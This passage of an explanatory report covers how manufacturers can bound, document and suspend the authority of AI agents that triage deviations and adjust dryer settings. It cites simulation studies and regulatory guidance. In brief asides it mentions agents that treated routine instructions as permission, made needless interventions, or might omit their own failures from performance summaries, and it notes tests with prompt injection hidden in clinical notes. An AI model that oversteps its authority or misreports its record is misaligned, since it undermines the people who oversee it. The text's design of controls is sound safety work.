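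The errors may not be independent. If an illegible scan causes mistakes at several steps, the errors will cluster in fewer reports, and the overall figure could be as high as 98%. Some errors, such as a clumsy sentence in a summary, will also be harmless. The calculation is a reason to test the whole workflow as well as each step, but it is therefore not a forecast of how often triage will fail.

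It also supports shorter chains. Zheng and colleagues typically limit each specialised agent in the drilling-data system to three or four steps because language models become less reliable over longer chains. In the tablet plant, a specialist could check the list of related records before the agent compares them. If the specialist caught every error up to that point, the remaining three steps would all be right about 94% of the time.

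### Where organisations have drawn the line

In public accounts of drug quality work, agents usually only make recommendations, and some are prototypes. Gourav Pandey, a quality lead at Takeda, built a set of agents that prepare for audits of contract manufacturers. *A Multi-Agent Audit Intelligence Framework For CDMO Quality Oversight* (Pandey and O'Connell, 2026) describes it as a research prototype that Pandey made in a personal capacity with invented data, and Takeda has not deployed it.

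Five specialised agents search different sources, such as procedures and past audit findings, and a coordinating agent combines the results. The agents cannot write to any GMP system. If two agents give conflicting answers, the system shows a person both sources. A person must review every output before it enters an official record, and the system sends low-confidence outputs for extra review.

Pandey's design is a sensible way to use an unreliable probability, because low confidence adds a check but high confidence never removes one. In Armesto and Kolb's formula, high confidence lets an agent act alone, so overconfidence removes a check. The disadvantage of Pandey's design is that people still have to review everything. Pandey recommends running a low-risk pilot alongside the manual process before real use, with the manual result as the reference where the two disagree.

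The consultancy ZS has designed agents for batch disposition, which two of its staff, Hegde and Jha, describe in *Building AI agents for drug manufacturing*, a 2025 article in the magazine Technology Record. One agent gathers and cleans data, another compares the batch with expected standards, a third arranges reviews, and a fourth recommends release, hold or rework. Human quality staff make the final decision.

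The agent that cleans the data may have more authority than this division suggests. If it removed an unusual tablet weight as a recording error, the agent making the recommendation and the person deciding might not see it. The article does not describe the cleaning rules, but a plant should treat the choice of which readings to discard as a separate decision. Hegde and Jha also write that the agents make recalls less frequent, but they provide no data for this and describe the work as a test.

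Companies in other industries have also kept agents' authority narrow. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, a minority of them in safety-critical or regulated fields. Those organisations deliberately limited AI's authority, in some cases to completing code inside components that people had designed. One bank required human review for all its AI systems, and its interviewee accepted slower work in exchange for lower risk. The interviews are about AI in software engineering, so they are only indirect evidence about factory quality decisions.

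Bosch and colleagues propose that an agent's authority should match the company's testing, data controls, technical safeguards and human oversight. Giving an agent more authority than these can support creates risk, and putting too many controls on a modest tool creates needless work. The researchers drew this hypothesis from the interviews and have not tested it quantitatively.

One of their interviewees described how engineers had extended the autonomy of a $5 million underwater vehicle without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later trial, it went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency shutdown. The tablet plant would make a similar mistake if it let the triage agent open CAPAs because its tags had been accurate, without first testing it on that task.

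An agent's authority also needs to be easy to reduce. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, warns that organisations under pressure to produce more tend to keep delegating more. It recommends recording error rates, including how often reviewers accept wrong outputs, and treating reductions in authority as routine. If the triage agent's tags became less accurate after a new tablet press arrived, the plant could go back to having the agent only recommend tags until someone had tested it on reports from that press.

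## What limits apply when an agent can change equipment or process settings?

When the triage agent is unsure about a tag, it can ask a specialist and leave the record unchanged until someone answers, but equipment keeps running while an agent waits. Suppose a reactor's cooling pump fails, the temperature rises 2 °C a minute and the contents can tolerate another 10 °C. An operator who has to approve the switch to a standby pump has five minutes to notice the request, understand it and respond. If the agent must always ask first, the delay could cause damage that the rule was meant to prevent.

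The criteria for delegating paperwork, such as severity and reversibility, still apply, but physical actions are often harder to undo. For example, cooling an overheated dryer does not restore a drug that the heat has already broken down.

Some processes change slowly enough that an operator would have time to decide what to do. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) simulated a chemical plant in which a change in the raw materials took about four hours to push the reactor pressure to its shutdown limit. Agents can also be too slow for some processes. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 3.84 seconds per decision for a small language model that controlled a simulated heating system. That would be fast enough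 for a dryer but not for a valve that has to respond several times a second.

### Design space

Manufacturers already let people and machines adjust a process within set limits without asking each time. In medicines, the closest precedent for agents is the design space, which comes from ICH Q8, a guideline from an international body of drug regulators and companies. A design space is a set of combinations of material properties and process settings that a company has shown will give a product of the right quality. The company proposes the space, and regulators assess and approve it. EMA explains that working within the approved space does not count as a change, while moving outside it does and normally starts a regulatory procedure.

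In an example from ICH's Q12 guideline, a powder blender may run at 10 to 20 revolutions per minute for 15 to 25 minutes. The blender turns 150 times at the lowest settings and 500 times at the highest, so the company needs evidence that both give a good blend. Once the company has that evidence, an agent could choose settings within limits that regulators have already accepted.

However, "not a change" is a regulatory term and does not mean that anyone may make the move. *EMA´s Questions and Answers relating to Flexibility in Manufacturing Conditions* describes a similar rule for a range that covers a single setting. The company can adjust the target within that range without regulatory action, but it manages the adjustment under its own quality system, so it still has to decide whether an agent may adjust the target.

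Separate ranges are also unsafe for settings that interact, so EMA wants such settings in a design space. For example, 65 °C might suit a batch of granules only at low airflow. If one agent raised the temperature to 65 °C while another raised the airflow, they would over-dry the batch even though each setting stayed within its own range.

A design space is evidence about which combinations of settings work for a process. It can establish that 64 °C gives good granules, but not that an agent had a good reason to choose that temperature. Its definition also doesn't cover how fast or how often a controller may move between settings.

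### Control bounds and safety interlocks

Chemical plants already use software to change process settings frequently, which is a precedent for agents. A basic controller keeps a temperature or pressure near its target value, called the set point. Advanced process control software adjusts several set points together, within bounds that engineers have fixed. For example, it might cut production as reactor pressure approaches its limit.

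An agent could work the same way, proposing set points while the basic controllers operate the valves. Engineers could limit the range of the set points and how far and how often the agent can change them. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), which concerns machines that process long rolls of material, uses a rate limit to protect equipment from abrupt changes in torque.

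The comparison is weaker on predictability. Engineers tune a conventional controller for one process and can calculate its response to a given set of readings. A language model may diagnose the same fault differently an hour later and start acting on the new diagnosis.

A safety interlock shuts equipment down, or keeps it from starting, when a specified hazard arises. It works independently of the controller, so it can stop a reactor whether a person, a conventional program or an agent caused the problem. This is the most valuable precedent, provided the agent cannot switch the interlock off or alter its limits. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of research on control systems, likewise assigns the formal guarantee of safety to a fast, certified element rather than the language model.

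Interlocks do little to protect product quality. An interlock that shuts down a dryer at 90 °C to prevent a fire will not keep granules from spoiling at 70 °C. An emergency shutdown also stops production and carries its own risks, so a plant should not treat the interlock as the agent's normal limit.

### Three limits on a dryer

Suppose the tablet plant dries its granules before pressing them and has validated the dryer from 55 to 65 °C. The plant lets an agent move the set point by up to 2 °C, at most once every ten minutes, to keep the moisture on target. The dryer's control software enforces these limits, so they hold even if the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

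| Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Stay between 55 and 65 °C | A set point of 75 °C from a misread digit | Running at 65 °C for hours |
| Move by 2 °C at most | A jump from 56 to 65 °C after one bad reading | Several moves in the same direction |
| Wait ten minutes between moves | Five moves in a few seconds | A move every ten minutes all day |

Suppose the moisture sensor drifts and shows the granules as wetter than they are. The agent raises the set point from 60 °C to 62 °C at 10:00, to 64 °C at 10:10 and to 65 °C at 10:20. It has obeyed every limit, but within 20 minutes the dryer is at the top of its validated range and the granules are getting too dry. If the real temperature swings by 1 °C around the set point, the granules will also spend some time at 66 °C, where the plant has no evidence about quality.

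The agent could overshoot even with a good sensor. If moisture takes 30 minutes to respond fully to a new temperature, the agent will make its second and third adjustments before the first has taken full effect.

The plant needs limits that account for the agent's earlier moves. It could make the agent wait 30 minutes between moves, to match the dryer's response, and cap its total movement at 4 °C per batch. Beyond that, the agent would have to ask an operator. The cap should count moves in both directions. Otherwise the agent could alternate between 60 and 62 °C, which the original limits would allow about 48 times in an eight-hour shift. Each batch should start again from 60 °C so that the agent can't use its new allowance to continue the previous batch's drift.

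Narrowing the agent's own range to 57–63 °C would leave room for normal temperature swings. None of these limits would reveal the faulty sensor, so the plant also needs a second measurement, such as a laboratory moisture test.

### Language models in simulated plants

Permitted moves also accumulated in Alhazmi's experiment, which used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with an unstable reactor. Basic controllers ran the valves. After an alarm, or otherwise every two hours, a language model received a summary of the plant's condition, named a likely fault and chose one action. It could adjust nine set points within bounds, switch on ready-made control functions, run an approved procedure, shut the plant down or do nothing. Software checked the size and timing of each action. For set points and control functions, it also simulated the next six hours and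 blocked moves that would make a shutdown more likely or bring the reactor too close to its limits.

Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times with each of four model set-ups, which gave 156 runs of 48 simulated hours. In some scenarios, the right decision was to leave the plant alone.

| Control above the basic controllers | Runs ending in an interlock shutdown | Needless interventions | Mean production (m³) |
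|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 39 | 0 of 15 | 754 |
| Conventional advanced control | 0 of 39 | 0 of 15 | 1,123 |
| Simple table of rules | 0 of 39 | 4 of 15 | 961 |
| Language models | 3 of 156 | 40 of 60 | 987 to 1,058 |

The models prevented nearly all the shutdowns that occurred under basic control. Conventional advanced control prevented all of them, produced more and never intervened needlessly. The models were clearly better than the table of rules at diagnosis. The main model's final diagnosis was correct in 26 of 39 runs, compared with 3 for the rules. Where a plant already has good advanced control, these results support letting a model advise operators on causes more than they support letting it change set points.

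In one of the three failures, the model GLM-5.2 responded to a disturbance that would have settled by itself. It made five moves between hours 4 and 10, and a vessel drained to its shutdown level in hour 17. In another, the same model diagnosed the fault correctly but then abandoned that diagnosis and adjusted the plant for a fault that did not exist. The validator had approved every action carried out in the failed runs. It checked each action separately over six hours, while the effects built up over 10 to 22 hours. Alhazmi writes that the validator rejected nothing in those runs but elsewhere reports two vetoes in one of them.

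The main model completed all 39 runs even when Alhazmi removed the validator, so the experiment does not show that the validator kept the plant safe. The validator also had access to the exact state of the process and the disturbance under way, which no real plant could provide. Alhazmi proposes two rules, one that checks sequences of moves and another that blocks an intervention when the plant would stay within limits without it. Under a cautious version of the second rule, a model in a small pilot ran the plant without handing over to an operator about 41% of the time, down from 100%.

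Counting shutdowns also misses constraint violations that don't cause one. In a further 192 runs without language models, the table of rules had only one shutdown but broke operating constraints for an average of 39 time steps per run, compared with 3 for conventional advanced control. Alhazmi does not report this figure for the language models, so they may have broken constraints despite having few shutdowns.

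Checks made a larger difference for a weak model. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated an acetone plant with 20 fault scenarios and 11 safety functions that the agents could not bypass. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop, compared with between 5 and 8 for three of the four models with some form of check. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops without a check, 7 when fixed rules screened its actions, and 15 when a language model judged them instead. Manufacturers should therefore not assume that a second model makes the first one safer. All four models were small, and stronger models might do better both as operators and as judges.

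A poorly placed limit can trigger unnecessary interventions. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let a language model choose purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A rule-based gate simulated each choice 30 minutes ahead and checked the result against nine constraints. In one large set of tests, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions arose because the product specification sat exactly on a safety limit. The dryer would have the same problem if its normal target were 65 °C, since ordinary temperature swings would look like violations.

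Without the gate, the agent reached new purity targets with less than 40% of the accumulated error of a conventional controller, but it was about ten times worse at holding a target when the feed changed. It may therefore make sense to let an agent choose a new target but not correct every small disturbance, even though both tasks change the same set point.

### Guidance on operational technology

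Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The main official advice on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published with eight partner agencies in December 2025. It is voluntary and addresses critical infrastructure such as power and water, but a factory can use most of it.

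The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They mean physical safety, so the sentence does not rule out an agent that adjusts a dryer for quality. They also advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates control logic, they recommend requiring a person to intervene when safety thresholds or other sensors trigger it.

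CISA and its partners recommend falling back to conventional automation or manual operation when the AI fails, with set thresholds for switching. *From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes a similar design for agents that respond to plant faults, in which control passes to the safety system if the agents don't find a safe plan within a time limit.

The right fallback depends on the fault. In Alhazmi's tests of fixed responses, cutting production by a quarter kept the plant running in every case of lost feed, but in only 9% of cases where the feed's composition had changed. Engineers therefore need to choose and test a fallback for each type of fault before they let an agent act.

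The agencies address separation from safety systems less directly. They list bypassed safety processes as a risk and want companies to include AI failures in their safety procedures. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving AI lasting access to that network. An agent that only advises on the dryer can work this way, but one that changes the set point must be able to send commands into the network. The plant should limit those commands to the set point and prevent the agent from accessing the interlocks.

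The closest follow-up is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), CISA and other agencies published in May. It covers AI agents in general, not factory equipment specifically. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it calls for human approval wherever "the cost of error is high" and puts reversibility ahead of efficiency. ASD's ACSC also advises organisations to deploy agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. The plant could introduce the dryer agent the same way as the triage agent, with an operator carrying out its suggestions at first. Any suggestions the operator refused would show where the agent's limits are too loose.

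## What should the written record contain, and when must it change?

An agent's limits can easily end up recorded in different places. The dryer agent's temperature range might be in the control software, its duties in the model's instructions, and its approval rules in an email from the head of production. An engineer who changes one of these may not know that the others exist.

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, software requirements researchers Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) describe two common faults in agent projects. Teams build agents for jobs that simpler software could do, and they leave an agent's authority, memory and stopping rules implicit in prompts and scripts. To address these faults, the paper proposes an Agency Justification Record, which helps a team decide whether to use an agent at all, and an Agentic Delegation Policy, which sets out what the agent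 may do.

### The Agency Justification Record

A team completes this record before it chooses a design, and keeps it afterwards to explain the choice. A task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria. The tablet plant might fill them in like this for its deviation-triage agent:

| Criterion | Question | Triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended task | Is it impossible to fix the steps in advance? | Partly. A search may need several attempts with different words |
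| Unstructured context | Does the task depend on free text or ambiguous information? | Yes. Operators describe the same fault in different ways |
| Cross-system actions | Must the task read or change other systems? | Yes. It uses the deviation database, batch records and equipment list |
| Evaluable progress | Can someone detect a poor result before it causes harm? | Yes for a wrong tag, less so for a missing one |
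| Bounded risk | Can the team contain the harm from an error? | Yes, if a specialist sets every class |
| Advantage over the baseline | What measurable gain would justify an agent? | Time spent gathering background falls from 40 to 20 minutes over 200 reports, with no more missed repeats than by hand |

Nobody can check the last criterion until the agent exists, but the team must still write down the measure and the threshold beforehand so that it cannot later pick whichever measure happened to improve.

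Arora and colleagues also list conditions that rule out an agent, however many criteria the task meets: a fixed workflow already performs adequately, nobody can verify the outcomes, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team wants several agents only because the design looks neat. At the tablet plant, the first condition is the most likely to rule out an agent, because a required equipment-number field and an ordinary database search might find most repeat problems. The plant should try those first.

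The ban on high-stakes actions is hard to apply to a whole task. Arora and colleagues approve an agent system for discharging hospital patients, which is high-stakes work. Their approval is consistent with the ban only if the ban applies to individual actions, since the system is allowed to prepare a discharge but not to order one.

The other example is a proposed agent that would comment on changes to computer code. The agent fails four of the six criteria, mainly because its inputs are structured and its steps predictable, and the recommendation in the record is to use a single call to a language model instead. A rejection like this is worth keeping because another team may propose the same agent a year later.

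### The Agentic Delegation Policy

If an agent is justified, the delegation policy describes its job in six parts. The hospital example has a coordinating agent and three specialised ones. The first specialised agent compares medication lists, the second deals with insurers and outpatient bookings, and the third drafts instructions for the patient.

| Part | What it specifies | Hospital example |
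|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, the measure of success and when to stop | Stop if chart data is still missing after two hours |
| Authority | What the agent may do, and with how much oversight | See the three tiers below |
| Information and memory | Trusted sources, and what the agent may keep | Delete the patient's details when the case closes, but keep anonymised patterns |
| Coordination | When to ask, hand over or escalate | Send conflicts between agents to a clinician |
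| Assurance | Logs, monitoring and tests | Log every use of patient data, and test with malicious instructions hidden in clinical notes |
| Evolution | Versions, retests and rollback | After a model upgrade, retest every authority limit and escalation rule |

The authority part has three tiers. In the autonomous tier, the hospital's agents may read charts, compare medication lists and look up appointments. In the advisory tier, they may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve. The prohibited tier covers signing a discharge order, sending instructions to the patient and changing standing medication orders.

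Arora and colleagues point out that letting an agent keep trying is a separate decision, which teams often forget to make. In their example, the coordinating agent must escalate a conflict after "N attempts", but they don't give N a value. A real policy needs a number, or the agent could keep retrying indefinitely.

The proposal has had very little testing. Arora and colleagues developed it with two senior practitioners, one from healthcare and one from business software, and applied it to the two invented examples. They report no use by a hospital or company, and call it a starting point. It is a reasonable checklist, but nobody has shown that it prevents mistakes. Drapeau's similar list for an agent's authority in medicines manufacturing covers decision rights, systems and data, required approvals, prohibited actions, stopping conditions and the person who remains accountable.

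### Fitting the record into a plant's existing documents

A plant already has documents that cover much of this for people. It can add the agent to those documents and collect the agent's limits in a one-page record.

| Existing document | What it covers | What to add for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Job description | A person's duties and manager | The accountable owner's duty to supervise the agent |
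| Delegation-of-authority table | Which role may approve which decision | Any decision the agent may take, and who may suspend it |
| Procedure | How staff carry out a task | Which steps the agent performs, and where a person takes over |
| System specification | What the software must do | The agent's account, tools, editable fields and technical limits |
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong and how the plant controls it | The reason for each limit, and the test results behind it |

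The agent doesn't need its own job description. A job description is for someone who can be trained, disciplined and held to account, and for the agent that person is its owner.

These documents will sometimes conflict. The proposal from Arora and colleagues does not rank them, so a plant has to write its own rule. A sensible order is the law first, then approved procedures and the delegation table, then the agent's record, and finally the system specification and settings. A lower document may narrow what a higher one allows but not widen it. If two documents at the same level conflict, the stricter one applies until the quality unit resolves the difference.

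When an agent's record conflicts with a procedure, the procedure governs, because the quality unit must approve procedures under 21 CFR 211.22 and staff must justify any departure from them. For example, if the deviation procedure requires a specialist to classify every event but the record lets the agent classify minor ones, the agent may only propose a classification, and the plant must correct the record.

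An agent's prompt instructions rank with the system settings. Shajari notes that telling a model to act as a research analyst may steer its behaviour but does not create an enforceable limit. The risk assessment is not ranked because it gives reasons rather than permissions. If it shows that a permitted action is unsafe, the owner should suspend that action and then change the document that allows it.

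### A one-page record for the triage agent

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Sort new deviation reports from tablet presses 1 to 4 so that each reaches the right specialist |
| Accountable owner | Head of quality assurance; the deputy head acts in the owner's absence |
| May do alone | Search closed deviations; write a summary; add the "possible repeat" tag if the estimated probability is at least 0.90 |
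| May propose | A class for the deviation; opening a CAPA |
| Must not do | Set a class; open a CAPA; add any other tag; edit, merge or close a record; change its own instructions or access |
| Data | Closed deviations from the past ten years; batch records and specifications for the same product and strength; the equipment list |
| Tools | Read access to these sources; write access to one tag field; no web access |
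| Memory | Keeps nothing between cases |
| Approvals | The assigned specialist sets the class; the CAPA owner decides whether to open a CAPA |
| Stop | After two failed searches, ten minutes on one report, or any instruction that conflicts with this record |
| Escalate | To the specialist on shift if the agent stops, if sources conflict, or if the report mentions an injury or shipped product; after 30 minutes without a reply, to the on-call quality manager |
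| While waiting | The report stays unclassified in the specialist's queue |
| Versions | Record 1.0; dated model snapshot, instructions and tools as listed in the approved configuration |
| Suspension | Anyone on shift may suspend the agent; only the owner, with a second quality reviewer, may restore it |
| Review date | 1 June 2027; the agent's authority lapses if nobody has renewed it by then |

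In this version the agent may propose a CAPA but not open one, although the plant has worked out a confidence threshold for opening them. The plant has tested the agent's tags but not its judgement about CAPAs, so no test results support the threshold yet. The agent may not use other tags because the plant's workflow software closes any record tagged "duplicate".

The data entry specifies the product and strength because a trusted document may not apply to the record being checked. In Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* (2026), Kayla Britt of Britt Biocomputing describes an agent that checks a process limit against a current, approved document for a different strength of the product. The result falls within that strength's limit, so the agent doesn't send the record to quality assurance as an exception. A data entry that said only "approved specifications" would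 have allowed the agent to use that document.

If everyone forgets the review date, the lapse returns the work to the specialists, whereas an ordinary review date would let the agent carry on for months. The specialists could manage for a while, since 1,000 reports a year is about four each working day.

### Repairing "handle routine deviations"

Suppose a draft of the record allowed the agent to "handle routine deviations". People in a meeting could easily approve this wording because each of them would read it differently. "Handle" might mean anything from summarising a report to closing it, and "routine" might mean minor, frequent or familiar. An air-pressure reading that fails five times in a year is a frequent and familiar deviation, but the repetition is a reason to look for a cause.

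The clause is also circular, because the agent would need to classify a deviation to find out whether it was allowed to handle it, and classification is a specialist's job. PharmOut calls ambiguity about authority limits a major quality risk, and OpenAI's agents have already treated routine instructions as permission.

The plant could replace the clause with four sentences:

- For each new report from presses 1 to 4, the agent searches closed deviations, summarises related ones and proposes a class.
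- It may add the "possible repeat" tag if its estimated probability is at least 0.90.
- It may not set a class, add another tag or change the status of a record.
- If the report concerns other equipment or a search does not finish, it changes nothing and notifies the specialist on shift.

To test the wording of the clause, the plant can give two specialists the clause and 20 old reports, and ask each separately what the agent may do with each report. Any disagreement shows where the wording is unclear. The plant can then use the same reports to test whether the agent follows the clause.

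### Change control under draft Annex 22

A record describes one agent at one time. The final part of draft Annex 22 has four provisions for what happens afterwards. In the version from PIC/S:

- Under 10.1, the manufacturer puts the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before use. It must assess any later change to decide whether to retest the model, and fully justify a decision not to.
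- Under 10.2, it controls the model's configuration and uses effective measures to detect unauthorised changes.
- Under 10.3, it regularly monitors the model's performance.
- Under 10.4, it regularly checks that inputs are still within the intended use, with defined measures of drift, meaning a gradual change in the data.

The scope of 10.1 includes changes outside the agent itself. If the plant redesigned its deviation form so that operators picked a fault from a menu instead of describing it, the agent would have much less text to search. The plant would need to assess the new form as a change to the agent's process. For a camera that inspects tablets, a new coating colour would also count, because the draft includes changes to physical objects that the model uses as input.

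The checks in 10.3 and 10.4 complement each other. Measuring performance shows more directly how well the agent works, but the plant must wait for specialists to judge that work. A change in the inputs can give an earlier warning. If scanned handwritten forms rise from 5% to 30% of reports, the plant can test the agent on scans before errors accumulate.

These provisions are optional for a language-model agent in non-critical work, but they are a good basis for the triage agent because a model that can vary needs at least as much monitoring as one that can't.

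Performance monitoring needs a baseline and a trigger. Suppose 95% of the triage agent's tags were correct in testing and it adds about 200 tags a year. Specialists could check 50 tags each quarter and withdraw the agent's permission to tag if six or more are wrong, which would put the sample's accuracy below 90%. If the agent's true accuracy is still 95%, this would happen by chance in only about 4% of quarters. If accuracy has fallen to 85%, the check has a 78% chance of detecting the fall in the first quarter. The plant would need a larger sample to detect a smaller fall as reliably.

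### When a supplier changes the model

Many agents depend on a model that runs on the supplier's computers, so the plant's change control covers a model the plant does not operate. *The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference* (Skelton, 2026), an article from the cloud company DigitalOcean, lists what a supplier may change without renaming the service. The supplier may update the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), store them at lower precision, change the software or hardware that runs the model, or replace the model.

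According to *Lack of foundation model versioning*, an entry in the risk catalogue of FINOS, a financial software foundation, the main consequence for customers is that they cannot test the new model before its behaviour affects their work. The remedy in FINOS's *Version (pinning) of the foundational model* is to pin the version and keep it in use until the customer has finished moving to a new one.

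Pinning a dated model snapshot helps, but it may cover only part of the service. tianpan.co's *Provider-Side Safety Drift* (2026), an engineer's blog post, explains that a snapshot fixes the weights but not the supplier's surrounding tools or its safety policy, such as the thresholds for blocking a request. Suppliers adjust these more often than the weights. At the tablet plant, a stricter filter might start blocking requests to summarise deviations that involve a toxic solvent. The triage agent would then fail on some of the most important reports, even though the model's name had not changed.

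The plant can look for such changes with a small set of fixed tests. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper for a machine-learning conference, proposes this for research that relies on hosted models. The tests check properties that should never change, such as the format of an answer, the tools the model calls and the requests it refuses. The plant could run 20 old deviations through the agent every morning and compare these properties with the approved results. A failed test would show that something had changed, but 20 cases are too few to prove that the agent is still accurate.

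When the plant plans a model change itself, it has time for a full comparison. IntuitionLabs advises companies to set acceptance criteria before running the new model, then run the same test set on both versions and record the differences case by case. The total score can hide a serious change. Suppose the old and new models each get 190 of 200 cases right, but the new one corrects eight old errors and makes eight new ones. If the new errors are all missed repeats on press 4, the plant could keep the agent off that press or reject the new model.

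Arora and colleagues would retest the escalation rules and the limits between authority tiers after every model upgrade, because accuracy alone is not enough for approval. A new model that finds more repeats but carries on after a failed search would be worse for the plant.

The plant also needs a written plan for returning to an earlier version. IntuitionLabs recommends that the plan state the exact version, how long the supplier will keep it available, what triggers a return to it and who may order the return. The time limit matters because suppliers retire old models. Pinning a version postpones the next test, which the plant should schedule well before the retirement date.

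### Which changes end a permission

Drapeau proposes that companies qualify a combination of five things, written as Person × Agent × Version × Use Case × Authority Envelope. In his example, a quality reviewer shows competence in working with an agent that retrieves records and drafts recommendations. Six months later, the company lets the same agent start workflows automatically. The reviewer, model and apparent use are the same, but the agent has new authority, so the earlier qualification no longer applies.

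The formula is a good reminder that a test result applies only to the arrangement tested. Following it literally would be expensive, because with 12 specialists and four model updates a year, the plant would have to qualify 48 new combinations a year for the triage agent alone. It could instead test each new version once and retrain the specialists only if the change affects what they see or have to check. Drapeau does not report any company having tried the full scheme.

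Some important changes also fall outside the five terms. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, sort the changes that can make an old permission out of date into six overlapping classes:

| Class of change | Example for the triage agent | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The supplier replaces the model, or the agent starts saving notes | Retest before it continues |
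| Capability | IT gives the agent access to complaint files | Decide again what it may do |
| Delegation | The agent passes searches to another agent | Give the other agent only the access that searching needs |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from tagging reports to opening CAPAs | Require separate permission |
| Trust context | A sentence in a contractor's report becomes a standing rule for the agent | Trace the source and review it |
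| Enforcement | Someone switches off an approval step or a log | Stop the agent |

A change of task is easy to miss because the agent itself doesn't have to change. The triage agent could still have the same model, tools and instructions when a manager first asks it to open a CAPA.

Zhang and Zhang separate two questions that a single permission usually combines. One is whether the permission survives a change. When people grant it, they list the kinds of change it can survive, and any other change suspends it. The other is how much the agent may do while the permission lasts. For this they set a fixed ceiling, B, and calculate the agent's current authority, P, from whatever authority someone proposes:

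P = P(proposed) ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in both". Suppose the triage agent's ceiling allows it to search, propose a class, tag and open a CAPA. If someone proposes to let it search, tag and close records, it may only search and tag, because the ceiling does not include closing records. Only a new decision by a person can raise the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's actions stay within the ceiling if software outside the agent's control checks every action and knows its real effects.

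An agent can stay within its ceiling and still have its permission suspended. If the supplier replaced the model, the new one might only try to add tags, which is well within the ceiling, but the permission would be suspended because the plant granted it to a different model. This is a formal argument, and Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often such changes occur or how much work the suspensions would cause. If a plant listed too few permitted changes, even correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions could suspend its agent.

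### Authority that shrinks with the evidence

Shajari distinguishes evidence that is valid, meaning genuine and in date, from evidence that applies to current conditions. After the plant installs press 5, the triage agent's results on presses 1 to 4 are still valid, but they do not apply to the new press. In Shajari's scheme, the agent's authority depends only on evidence that is both valid and applicable, and it shrinks when some of that evidence no longer meets both conditions.

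Shajari tested this with a simulated trading agent that could place orders of up to $10,000 by itself. The evidence for the agent came from normal market conditions. When the market entered a state that the evidence did not cover, the software cut the limit to $1,000, removed access to live trading and let the agent only propose orders, even though the agent itself had not changed. The agent regained its authority when normal conditions returned. Changing a dashboard's colour theme, which had no bearing on the evidence, did not affect the agent's authority.

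In another test, two policies led to different outcomes after the same loss of evidence. The cautious one required the cuts described above, while the more tolerant one set the limit at $5,000 and allowed live trading to continue. Evidence can therefore show that an agent has less support than before, but the company has to decide how much authority to take away. It should record that decision beforehand, when nobody is under pressure to keep the agent running.

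The experiments cover one simulated field and test whether the software follows its rules, not whether the rules are complete. The software could react to an unusual market only because someone had recorded that the evidence depended on a normal one. It might not have helped the drugmaker whose deviation classifier had learned from a sterile site, because nobody there seems to have recorded that the classifier's results depended on the site. A plant should therefore list the equipment, products, sites, forms and model version that each test result depends on.

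### What should justify wider authority

If the triage agent tags well for six months, its owner may want it to open CAPAs. Its tagging record does not cover that decision, so the plant needs a separate set of cases in which experienced staff have already decided whether a CAPA was necessary. The set needs to be large enough to support the 0.97 threshold.

The evidence also has to come from outside the agent. Zhang and Zhang accept that an agent's task history may help a company decide how much authority to grant it within the existing ceiling. But if the agent can produce the evidence that earns it more authority, the ceiling is the only firm security limit. An agent that wrote its own performance summaries could gain authority by leaving out its failures, even if nobody intended this. The plant should draw the cases from the deviation database instead of the agent's log, and have specialists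 score them.

Savings and backlogs can justify the cost of a test, but they don't show whether the agent is safe. A supplier's announcement that a new model is more capable doesn't show this either.

If the results meet criteria the plant set beforehand, the owner can propose the change and the quality unit can approve it through change control. A trial period is sensible. For example, specialists could review the first 50 CAPAs within a day. Shajari's model allows this gradual expansion, but the experiments did not test it.

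The agent's account should never allow more than the written record does. When authority widens, the plant should therefore approve the new record before changing the account. When authority narrows, it should restrict the account before correcting the record.

### What should suspend authority at once

Narrowing an agent's authority needs much less proof than widening it. Zhang and Zhang always permit narrowing, and a plant can follow the same principle by letting anyone on shift suspend the agent. A mistaken suspension of the triage agent means a few hours of sorting by hand. Suspending the dryer agent could interrupt a batch, so the record must also specify what takes over, such as the conventional controller at a fixed temperature.

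Some events call for immediate suspension, while others justify a smaller cut:

| Event | Immediate response | Before authority returns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to close a record | Suspend it | Find out why, and retest its limits |
| A log, approval step or access control fails | Suspend it | Repair and test the control |
| Someone changes the model, instructions or tools without approval | Suspend it | Assess the change and retest |
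| The agent has no owner or deputy | Suspend it | Appoint an owner |
| A missed repeat leads to a serious quality problem | Suspend it | Investigate, and test on similar cases |
| Six of 50 tags are wrong | Let it propose tags only | Pass a new test on recent reports |
| Reports arrive from a new press | Exclude that press | Test on reports from that press |

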